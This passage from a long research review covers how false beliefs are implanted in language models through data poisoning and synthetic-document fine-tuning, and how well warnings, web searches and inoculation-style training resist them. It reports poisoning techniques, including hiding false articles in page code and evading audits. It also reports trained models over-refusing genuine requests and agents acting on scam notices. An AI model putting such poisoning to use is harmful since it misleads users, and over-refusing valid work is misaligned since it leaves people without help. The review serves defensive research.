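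An implanted belief is a false claim that a model learned in training and now treats as true in its answers. "Belief" here refers only to the model's behavior, whether or not models believe things as people do.

### How a falsehood gets into the weights

NYU Langone's medical poisoning experiment simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. One of the falsehoods was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers also showed how to hide such an article in a web page's code, where a program that gathers training data could collect it but a human visitor would not see it. Corrupting 0.001 percent of all the training text was enough to raise the risk of harm. The corrupted share of the text on one topic probably matters more, and a few pages could make up most of the text on an obscure procedure.

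Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false statements in training data. They further trained four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, as developers do to keep a model up to date, on statements about 52 simple facts such as the capital of France. A minority of false statements among true ones did fairly little harm. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. That rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when half were false, and passed 55 percent when 90 percent or more were false.

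The change was much less gradual over the course of training. A model would keep the right answer for a long stretch and then switch quickly. When every statement was false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Answers that matched neither the true nor the false version mostly stayed between 25 and 35 percent, so the training replaced right answers with wrong ones without making the models noticeably vaguer. Unclear answers are a crude measure of doubt, but a rise in them might have alerted a developer or meant there was some doubt for a warning to strengthen.

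### How firmly a model holds an implanted belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make implanted beliefs as firm as possible to learn whether developers could use them as a safety tool. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim to be implanted is true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised the documents. The researchers fine-tuned the target model on 40,000 of them per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim everywhere. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

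Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law or bakers baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others were technical, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, or plausible news, such as Kansas voters approving an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 (they rejected it). For comparison, the researchers gave an unaltered copy of the model each claim in a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions.

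The first test measured generality, meaning whether the model used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it. For the cake claim, the tasks were to write smart-oven software, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the trained and the prompted models usually relied on the false claim, except when it was absurd. A third method, which edits particular facts directly in the weights, mostly failed this test.

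When Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns, the trained models mostly stuck to it and often argued back, while the prompted models often gave it up. The researchers also set up situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. A model that was only pretending to believe a plausible claim often dropped it in these situations, but the trained model usually did not.

Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that learn from the numbers inside a model to tell true statements from false ones. The probes classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, in both trained and prompted models. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, picked out most of the falsehoods. It failed on the most plausible ones, including all of those about events after the model's original training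 data ended. Where it succeeded, it may have been detecting a side effect of the synthetic documents, which often described their claims as surprising.

### Telling the model to doubt itself

Slocum and colleagues tried three system prompts that come close to a forewarning about the model's own knowledge. In the mildest, they asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering. In a stronger version, they added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief. They began the strongest with "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles.

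The mildest warning had almost no effect on models trained on the false claim. Their belief fell slightly as the warnings gave more information, and slightly further when the strongest warning was in the user's message. The same warnings substantially reduced belief in models that had only read the claim in a prompt. Given the strongest warning, the trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

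A general warning could hardly be stronger than this one. It was true, it identified training as the source of the problem, and the question that followed was always about the implanted claim, so the model did not have to work out which topic to doubt. A developer who doesn't know that the training data has been corrupted can honestly write only something like the mildest version. However, the scoring may hide a small benefit, because Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers. If a warning made a model hedge instead of repeating the falsehood, the results would not show that improvement.

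Longer reasoning did not help either. When the researchers had Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, examine its beliefs for up to about 1,200 tokens, it reversed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one answer it gave 350°F as the common advice for cakes but then settled on the implanted figure of 450°F, so the right answer was evidently still available to the model.

Asking the model to find the error in a text that stated the false claim worked better, though only for the absurd claims. The model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. The model trained on the false Kansas result, when shown its own account of the vote, disputed a minor detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed. A warning can apparently still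 help a model reject an implanted belief if that belief conflicts with much of its other knowledge.

After a cruder form of the training, models could sometimes name the implanted claim, but probably because it was a prominent topic and not because they doubted it. They named it about as often when the researchers described the recent training as true. Asking about "surprising beliefs" also often brought up the claim. A developer could audit a model with that question, but an attacker could defeat the audit by leaving words like "surprising" out of the training documents.

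These results come from models of 2024 and 2025. In the families that Slocum and colleagues compared, larger models held implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones, so greater capability alone did not solve the problem. Slocum and colleagues also used unusually one-sided training data, with thousands of consistent documents about each falsehood. A false claim that a model learns from a few web pages may be easier to dislodge.

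### Warnings inside the training documents

The warning could also appear as a label on each false document. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Negation Neglect* with six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They wrote documents presenting each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document saying that the content was fabricated and that nobody should believe it.

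Before training on documents that asserted false claims, a large Qwen model answered as if the claims were true 2.5 percent of the time. Training raised this to 92.4 percent when the documents had no warnings and to 88.6 percent when they did, so the warnings prevented about 4 percent of the increase. When the original model instead read the documents with warnings in its context, the rate was only 15.3 percent. The model could understand the warnings, but training on them did not teach it to disbelieve the claims.

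Other labels also failed in a smaller Qwen model, where belief rose above 97 percent even when the labels described the claims as fiction or gave them a 3 percent chance of being true. Naming the real winner held belief to 39.9 percent. Putting the denial into the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best, leaving belief at 0 and 7 percent for the two claims tested. Mayne and colleagues argue that training is biased towards representing a claim as true. Despite this, a model can learn to deny the claim, but further training tends to undo the denial.

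Slocum and colleagues had found the same weakness with shorter disclaimers, which reduced belief only in absurd claims. The exception was a model trained on conversations whose system prompt described the claims as false and told it to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer held the false belief, perhaps because it had learned the claim as part of a role. An informal experiment by gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, also suggests that familiar framings help, such as attributing the text to a known fiction author or quoting an expert who denies it.

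A notice at the top of a hoax page may protect a model that retrieves the page but do almost nothing for one that later trains on it.

### Effects on later decisions

A falsehood in a model's weights can also affect tasks in which nobody asks about it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measured this with a guessing game. A fixed rule selected one of eight cities as a country's capital, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities.

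After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. In the game, however, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. Accuracy fell further, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. Models could also answer a direct question correctly and still choose wrongly in the game. After training on half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the false capital replaced a correct choice.

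Tian and Rizoiu then retrained one model on the true capitals. It again preferred them in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons, but won only 10.8 percent of its games, slightly worse than chance. A model that had the same retraining but had never been trained on false statements won 88.4 percent. The first model rarely picked the false capital, and its yes-or-no answers were close to random, so this looks more like general damage than a lingering belief. When the original training had included false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the retrained model kept most of its accuracy, at 82.7 percent.

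The second experiment used real misinformation from Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, people posted that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. Actually, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers included the number 183. In a further test, models learned the false story from passages that used the phrase "arrests for arson", even when the passages gave the correct number, 24.

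Tian and Rizoiu did not test any warnings, but their results suggest how one could fail. A model warned that the figure of 183 is wrong might reject the number but still believe the story. It might also answer a direct question correctly and still make bad decisions on the subject, so a test of the warning should include both questions and decisions.

### People who have forgotten the source

People are in a similar position when they are sure of a fact but have forgotten where they read it. A warning about one newspaper doesn't help them if they can't tell which of their beliefs came from it. The forewarned listeners in the study by Karanian and colleagues could check the spoken summary against their memory of the film. If they had lost track of which details came from the film, they would have had much less to check the summary against. This comparison between people and models is an inference,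 since none of these experiments tested both on the same task.

A model may have information about a source and still not use it. In a discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a co-author describes rough early tests on retracted scientific papers. Some models presented a paper's conclusions as fact when asked about the subject, even though they identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The tests are hard to interpret, though, because the training data may also have contained pre-retraction copies of the papers.

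Churina and colleagues compare their results with the illusory truth effect, in which a false statement seems truer to people after repeated exposure, even if they know the right answer. But the same *Negation Neglect* author understands the human research to show that labelling a statement false cancels this effect, at least in the short term. If so, people resist labelled falsehoods much better than models do in training. The bushfire result has a closer human parallel, because people also tend to remember the gist of a story after they forget exact details such as a number.

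### Sending the model to an outside source

A warning may be more useful if it tells the model to look something up. Slocum and colleagues simulated this by giving trained models a partly written answer in which the model had already searched the web and received a detailed, true account. Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially, and much further than when the researchers told the models to scrutinise themselves or pointed out contradictions. The same account also helped when it came from a user or the system prompt, though it helped least in the system prompt. A developer who knows about a particular falsehood could therefore supply the truth directly.

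However, the models were not especially good at recognising the truth. When the simulated search returned a false account, an unaltered model accepted it about as readily as the trained models had accepted the true one. Searching the web thus replaces a falsehood the model learned in training with whatever the search finds, which an attacker may also have planted. But the model can at least reread and compare those pages, and the warnings described in earlier sections apply to them.

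Slocum and colleagues supplied the search themselves, so they did not test whether a warning would lead a model to run one. An instruction to search only when unsure would probably miss an implanted belief, because the false answer seems as well founded to the model as any other. Requiring a search for every claim of a certain kind, such as drug doses or legal deadlines, seems safer.

A separate program can also check a model's answers for false claims, without relying on the model to detect them. The NYU Langone researchers compared models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, and caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content from poisoned models. That figure does not measure how many true statements the program would also flag.

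## Training a model to resist

If training can instill a falsehood in a model so firmly that warnings barely shift it, training might also instill resistance to falsehoods. In the early 1960s, the psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested a similar idea on people. Before an attack on a belief, some people read arguments supporting it, while others read arguments against it along with refutations. The refutations gave better protection against the later attack. McGuire called the method inoculation, because a vaccine can also contain a weakened form of the disease it protects against.

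In inoculation theory, a forewarning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to defend what they believe. Weakened falsehoods then teach them which arguments or tricks to expect and how to answer them. The theory therefore predicts that a warning combined with this practice will protect people better than a warning alone.

### How much practice helps people

The benefit of inoculation against modern misinformation seems modest. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and improved people's ability to tell it from real information by 0.20 standard deviations.

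The first figure may be unreliable. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind it should not have been included, mostly because they measured something other than belief in misinformation. They also found implausible sample sizes. The second figure is probably more reliable, since the main fault they identify is that it omits at least two studies. Simchon and colleagues also found that inoculation improves discrimination, although other researchers dispute this, as an earlier section described.

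The protection also fades. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, measured how quickly it does so in five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Among participants who had no preparation, the average estimate of agreement among scientists fell from 84 to 80 percent. Among those who had first read an inoculation message, it rose from 85 to 92 percent, probably because the message also informed them about the real consensus. The difference between the inoculated and control groups was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

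The *Bad News* game had a similar effect at first, 0.78 standard deviations, but it was no longer significant after nine days. The effect of a short video about emotional language started much lower, at 0.30, but was still 0.23 after 29 days.

Maertens and colleagues also tested repeat sessions, or "boosters". Some people who had seen the video watched a second one about nine days later. When the second video reviewed how to recognise emotional language, the effect at 29 days was 0.44. When it only reminded them of the threat from misinformation, the effect was 0.26, hardly more than with no second video. This ranking is tentative because the researchers compared each group only with an uninoculated one. But it fits their other main result, that how much people remembered predicted lasting resistance better than how motivated they felt, so repeating the warning seems to add little if people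 have forgotten what to look for.

Tests can also work as practice. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), the inoculation effect lasted at least three months when researchers tested people regularly, but without regular tests it was no longer significant after two months.

### What this predicts for a model

If inoculation wears off in people mainly because they forget it, it should last longer in models, whose weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. A model that has learned to resist falsehoods should not need a reminder a month later. Its resistance also should not weaken as the context grows, though the effect of a warning in the prompt may.

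But developers often train a model again, and this later fine-tuning can undo what it learned earlier. It is probably a model's closest equivalent to forgetting. Mayne and colleagues found that a model could learn to deny a false claim and then stop denying it after further training.

When practice consists of examples in a prompt, results have not supported the prediction that it works better than a bare warning. In the main experiment with false notices, neither prebunk worked better than the 44-word forewarning. However, a model only reads the examples in a prebunk. Fine-tuning is closer to practice, because developers can adjust the model's weights towards the right response over hundreds of examples.

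### Training on false notices

Kanaan and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, separate from those in their main experiment. In each training conversation, the user showed the model a message, listed four possible actions and requested one of them. The user also told the model to do nothing and explain why if no action was appropriate.

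The target response to a genuine notice was to take the requested action, such as submitting a form or sending a payment. For each of the 249 false notices, the target was to take no action and reply with the same sentence, telling the user that the message showed signs of being false or a scam and advising them to verify it through an official channel.

The researchers also trained a control version of each model for the same number of steps on genuine requests only. They trained each version three times, with different random starts. They then tested the models on the 204 real attacks mentioned earlier and 203 genuine requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks and the percentage of genuine requests that the models acted on. As in the earlier experiments, the models sometimes rated the message's credibility first.

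| Model | Real attacks: untrained | Control | Trained to resist | Genuine requests: untrained | Control | Trained to resist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

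When the models rated messages first, the defensive training cut Llama's harmful actions by about two thirds and Gemma's by more than four fifths. Adding a prebunk to the untrained models' prompts lowered the rate only to 56.4 percent for Llama and 85.3 percent for Gemma.

The control versions acted on more attacks than the untrained models. Every training example had ended with the model carrying out the user's request, so they apparently learned to act whenever a user asked. Kanaan and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hahm and colleagues, that fine-tuning a model on harmless agent tasks makes it more likely to carry out harmful ones. A company that trains an assistant only on routine office work might therefore remove some of its caution without noticing. It would do better to include some requests that the assistant should refuse.

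The control also affects how large the benefit looks. Defensive training lowered Llama's harmful actions by 70 percentage points compared with the control, but by only 50 compared with the untrained model. The first figure measures the effect of including the false notices in the training. The second is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to train a model at all.

Llama lost almost none of its usefulness, but Gemma's rate of acting on genuine requests fell to 83.9 percent, from 97.5 before training and 99.3 in the control. If one message in 20 were false, a harmful action would have to do between three and four times as much harm as a missed useful one for Gemma's training to be worthwhile. By the same calculation, it would have to do about 35 times as much harm to justify the forewarning given to Gemini 3.6 Flash in the notice experiment. The two tests used different models and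 messages, but the gap is large.

### Without a rating question

Training protected the models less when they did not rate the message first, as in normal use. Llama still acted on 71 percent of the attacks. Its three training runs gave such different results that the true effect, compared with the control, could be anything from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. A developer who trained Llama this way once might get a well-protected model or one with no protection.

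Gemma did better, acting on 44 percent of attacks and 99 percent of genuine requests. It became less useful only with the rating question, which made the trained model refuse more attacks and more genuine requests. In signal detection terms, the question lowered the model's criterion for refusing.

Adding a prebunk to the trained models had a similar effect. It cut harmful actions to 12.9 percent in Llama and 7.4 percent in Gemma, but it also cut genuine actions to 76.0 and 71.6 percent. Kanaan and colleagues advise against this combination. They did not report testing the shorter forewarning on the trained models, which might reduce genuine actions less. Still, developers should not assume that a warning that helped a model before training will help it afterwards.

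### Refusing a false premise

Training can also target what a model writes. Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuning seems to make models more likely to accept what users tell them, so further tuning might reverse some of that effect.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with drugs that have two names, such as Tylenol, a brand name for acetaminophen. They asked models to write a persuasive letter warning that a brand-name drug had new side effects and telling people to take the generic version instead. The letter makes no sense because the two are the same drug. The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, so a model that wrote the letter did not do so out of ignorance.

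GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drug pairs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Chen and colleagues then told the models that they could reject the request, and asked them to recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94 percent of the requests and explained that the drugs were the same. GPT-4o mini rejected 62 percent. Llama 3 8B also began to refuse most of the requests, but usually without giving the right reason.

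These additions are more specific than a forewarning because they direct the model to the fact that exposes the error. A developer could not write such a hint for every possible false premise, so Chen and colleagues trained two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, to respond well without the hints. Each of the 300 training examples paired the original prompt with a larger model's response to the improved one. Training Llama took less than an hour and cost under $10 in rented computing.

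The researchers then tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12 to 100 percent, with the correct reason in 79 percent of cases. Llama's rose from 30 to 99 percent, with the correct reason in 70 percent. Both models also rejected more false requests about singers, writers and places with two names.

The training may have caused excessive refusals, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it did not. They tested the models on 20 requests that a model should fulfil, based on real drug recalls, government announcements and plausible event cancellations. The trained GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 of them and the trained Llama only 12. Each refusal came with the explanation that the request might be unrealistic, which is reasonable for a false request but doesn't help someone who has a real drug recall to announce.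 Twenty requests give only a rough estimate, but a refusal rate of 25 to 40 percent would make a model hard to use for requests like these.

The models' scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed after training. These scores can't rule out over-refusal, because most of the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning and contain few valid requests that a model might refuse.

### Immunising a model with fact-checked claims

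Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose a broader version that they call model immunisation. A developer adds a small "dose" of false claims to the fine-tuning data, labels each one as false and pairs it with a correction. The developer also keeps these claims separate from the rest of the data so that no one later uses them as facts.

Raza and colleagues argue that this method teaches a model about truth more directly than ordinary training on human preferences does. People comparing two answers may prefer the accurate one, but they also reward style and helpfulness, so the model receives a mixed signal about truth.

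They tested the idea on four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights, using 1,611 fact-checked claims about politics, health and science. At a dose of 5 percent, the models rejected an average of 76 percent of 200 new false claims, up from 46 percent. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40 to 53 percent, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge.

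Increasing the dose raised rejections, but with diminishing returns. In Mistral 7B, rejections rose from 47.5 percent to 64.5 percent with a 2 percent dose, 79 percent with a 5 percent dose, and 85 percent with a 20 percent dose. The 20 percent dose also lowered the general knowledge score from 58.4 to 55.2 percent. Raza and colleagues recommend a dose of 5 to 10 percent.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Raza and colleagues did not measure how often the immunised models rejected true claims. The rest of their training data consisted of questions and answers about short texts, so the only claims the models practised judging were false. A model could do well on the test by learning to reject any claim that resembled the false ones it was trained on. The improvement on TruthfulQA suggests that the models learned something more useful, but does not prove it.

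A model trained this way may also absorb the false claims. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that without clear labels, immunisation becomes poisoning. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that labels alone may not be enough, because their models came to believe documents full of warnings. Corrections probably matter more than labels, since naming the real winner of the Olympic race reduced belief much more than labelling the documents as fiction. Immunisation may be safer still because it trains a model to answer a claim with a correction, whereas Mayne and colleagues trained models on whole documents that asserted the claims. Researchers could test this by asking immunised models to make decisions that depend on the false claims, as Tian and Rizoiu did with capital cities.

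The psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko made a similar case for immunisation in a 2026 commentary on the study of hospital notes and social media posts. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, they recommend inoculation prompting. A developer who has to train a model on examples of bad behaviour adds an instruction asking for that behaviour. The aim is for the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction and to behave well without it.

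Despite its name, inoculation prompting differs from McGuire's proposal because the model does not practise refuting anything. It is closer to the exception Slocum and colleagues found, in which a model learned false claims only as a pretence. The method might therefore limit what a model absorbs from false training data, but there is less reason to expect it to help when the model later reads a false document.

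### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Of these experiments, only the one by Kanaan and colleagues measured both kinds of error before and after training. If we count each action as accepting a message, the formulas from the section on suspicion give an estimate of d, the model's ability to tell true from false. With the rating question, d rose from 1.2 to 2.4 in Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 in Gemma. Without it, d rose from 0.5 to 1.9 in Llama and from 0.4 to 2.5 in Gemma. These estimates are rough because some of the rates are close to 100 percent, but a change in the criterion alone could not produce the pattern in the table. The forewarning in the notice experiment did not produce a similar improvement in the choice of actions.

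In the trained models, the prebunk lowered the estimated d from 2.4 to 1.8 for Llama and left it at 2.0 for Gemma, so the additional safety came from the models refusing more of everything.

Training may have worked partly because the models could already tell the messages apart to some extent but did not use that ability when they acted. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) supports this idea. It tested eight models that could correct a false premise when asked about it directly but often let it pass in a routine task. It found signs inside the open models that they had detected the error and still moved towards compliance. Two methods of countering this substantially improved correction rates without making the models' writing worse. Chen and colleagues' models could likewise recognise that the two drugs were the same but had to learn to act on it.

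The trained models may have learned to recognise urgency and threats rather than falsehood. In the training pair that Kanaan and colleagues print in full, the false notice tells students to reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. or lose their funding, while the genuine one announces that registration for a volunteer fair is open. A model could therefore succeed by refusing anything with a deadline and a penalty. Real scams often have both, which would help such a model on the test, but it would also refuse a genuine last reminder from the financial aid office.

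Over-refusal is therefore a serious but not decisive objection to training. Llama learned to refuse most attacks while still acting on nearly all the genuine requests, so a model can avoid the problem, at least on messages like these. The obvious remedy is to add suspicious-looking but genuine messages to the training data. Chen and colleagues included no valid requests among their 300 examples, and their models refused many valid requests afterwards. Kanaan and colleagues used equal numbers of false and genuine notices, and their models mostly did better. The tasks differ too much to prove that balanced training data caused the difference, but it is the most likely explanation.

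### New falsehoods and new attackers

Training a model on a few hundred falsehoods is useful only if its resistance transfers to other falsehoods. When Raza and colleagues trained a model on health claims alone, it rejected 84 percent of new false health claims, 69 percent of false science claims and 62 percent of false political claims. If its rejection rate before training was near the 46 percent average in their main test, about half of the improvement carried over to the other subjects.

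In Chen and colleagues' experiment, models trained to resist false requests about common drugs also resisted them about cancer drugs and even singers. But every false request treated two names for one thing as names for two different things, so the models may have learned to detect just that error. We can infer little from the results about how they would handle an invented blood test or a forged invoice.

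Raza and colleagues hope the training will transfer more broadly because misinformation often has a recognisable style, with hedged claims ("some experts believe"), invented citations and emotional language. A model that learned these patterns could reject false claims on subjects it had never practised. But careful writers also hedge, and the falsehoods that are hardest for models to reject may not have these patterns. HealthExec reports that professional clinical language made false medical claims especially convincing to models, whereas most styles of fallacious argument made the same claims less convincing. Training a model to notice bad arguments could therefore improve its resistance to claims it already resists fairly well.

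An attacker who knows that a model refuses urgent requests can write a calm one, and an attacker with access to the model can try different versions until one works. Kanaan and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt in this way. They also used the same four tools in training and testing, so we don't know whether the models would be as careful with a tool that was not used in training.

Defenders of training can reply that this weakness is not specific to it, since attackers can also adapt to a warning in a prompt. A developer can also collect the attacks that succeed and train the model on them. Raza and colleagues propose regular booster updates of this kind, and the low cost of Chen and colleagues' training suggests that small models could receive them often. But each update responds to attacks that have already worked, and it may weaken what the model learned earlier or make it more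 suspicious of genuine messages, so the developer would have to repeat both halves of the test every time.

### Claims the model can't check

A model cannot learn from training whether a particular office has moved or a deadline has changed. If a false notice is identical in style to a genuine one, d is zero and training can only change how readily the model acts. Kanaan and colleagues tested the trained models on real attacks, many of which look like scams, but reported no results for the logistics notices that had caused warned models so much trouble.

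A refusal is also a poor response to a notice that is probably genuine. The fixed sentence at least told the user to verify the message, but an agent with a search tool could do that itself. Developers could train it to check the organisation's own website or ask the user for confirmation, and to refuse only if the check fails. Kanaan and colleagues recommend research on connecting a model's uncertainty to such checks. The training would have to include both trustworthy and untrustworthy sources, because an attacker may also control the page the agent finds.

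A model also has to accept good corrections while resisting bad ones. Training only on false corrections could make it resist both, as the copied answers did in Ni's experiments.

The outdated documents that Ahmed and colleagues collected would make suitable training material. A model could not succeed by always trusting or always rejecting them, because the right answer depends on the date. The smaller models were worse at using the date and might benefit from practice. Similar examples could teach a model to prefer an official register to an anonymous comment, as long as the official source is sometimes the outdated one. Otherwise the model would learn to trust anything that looks official, and attackers already imitate official sources.
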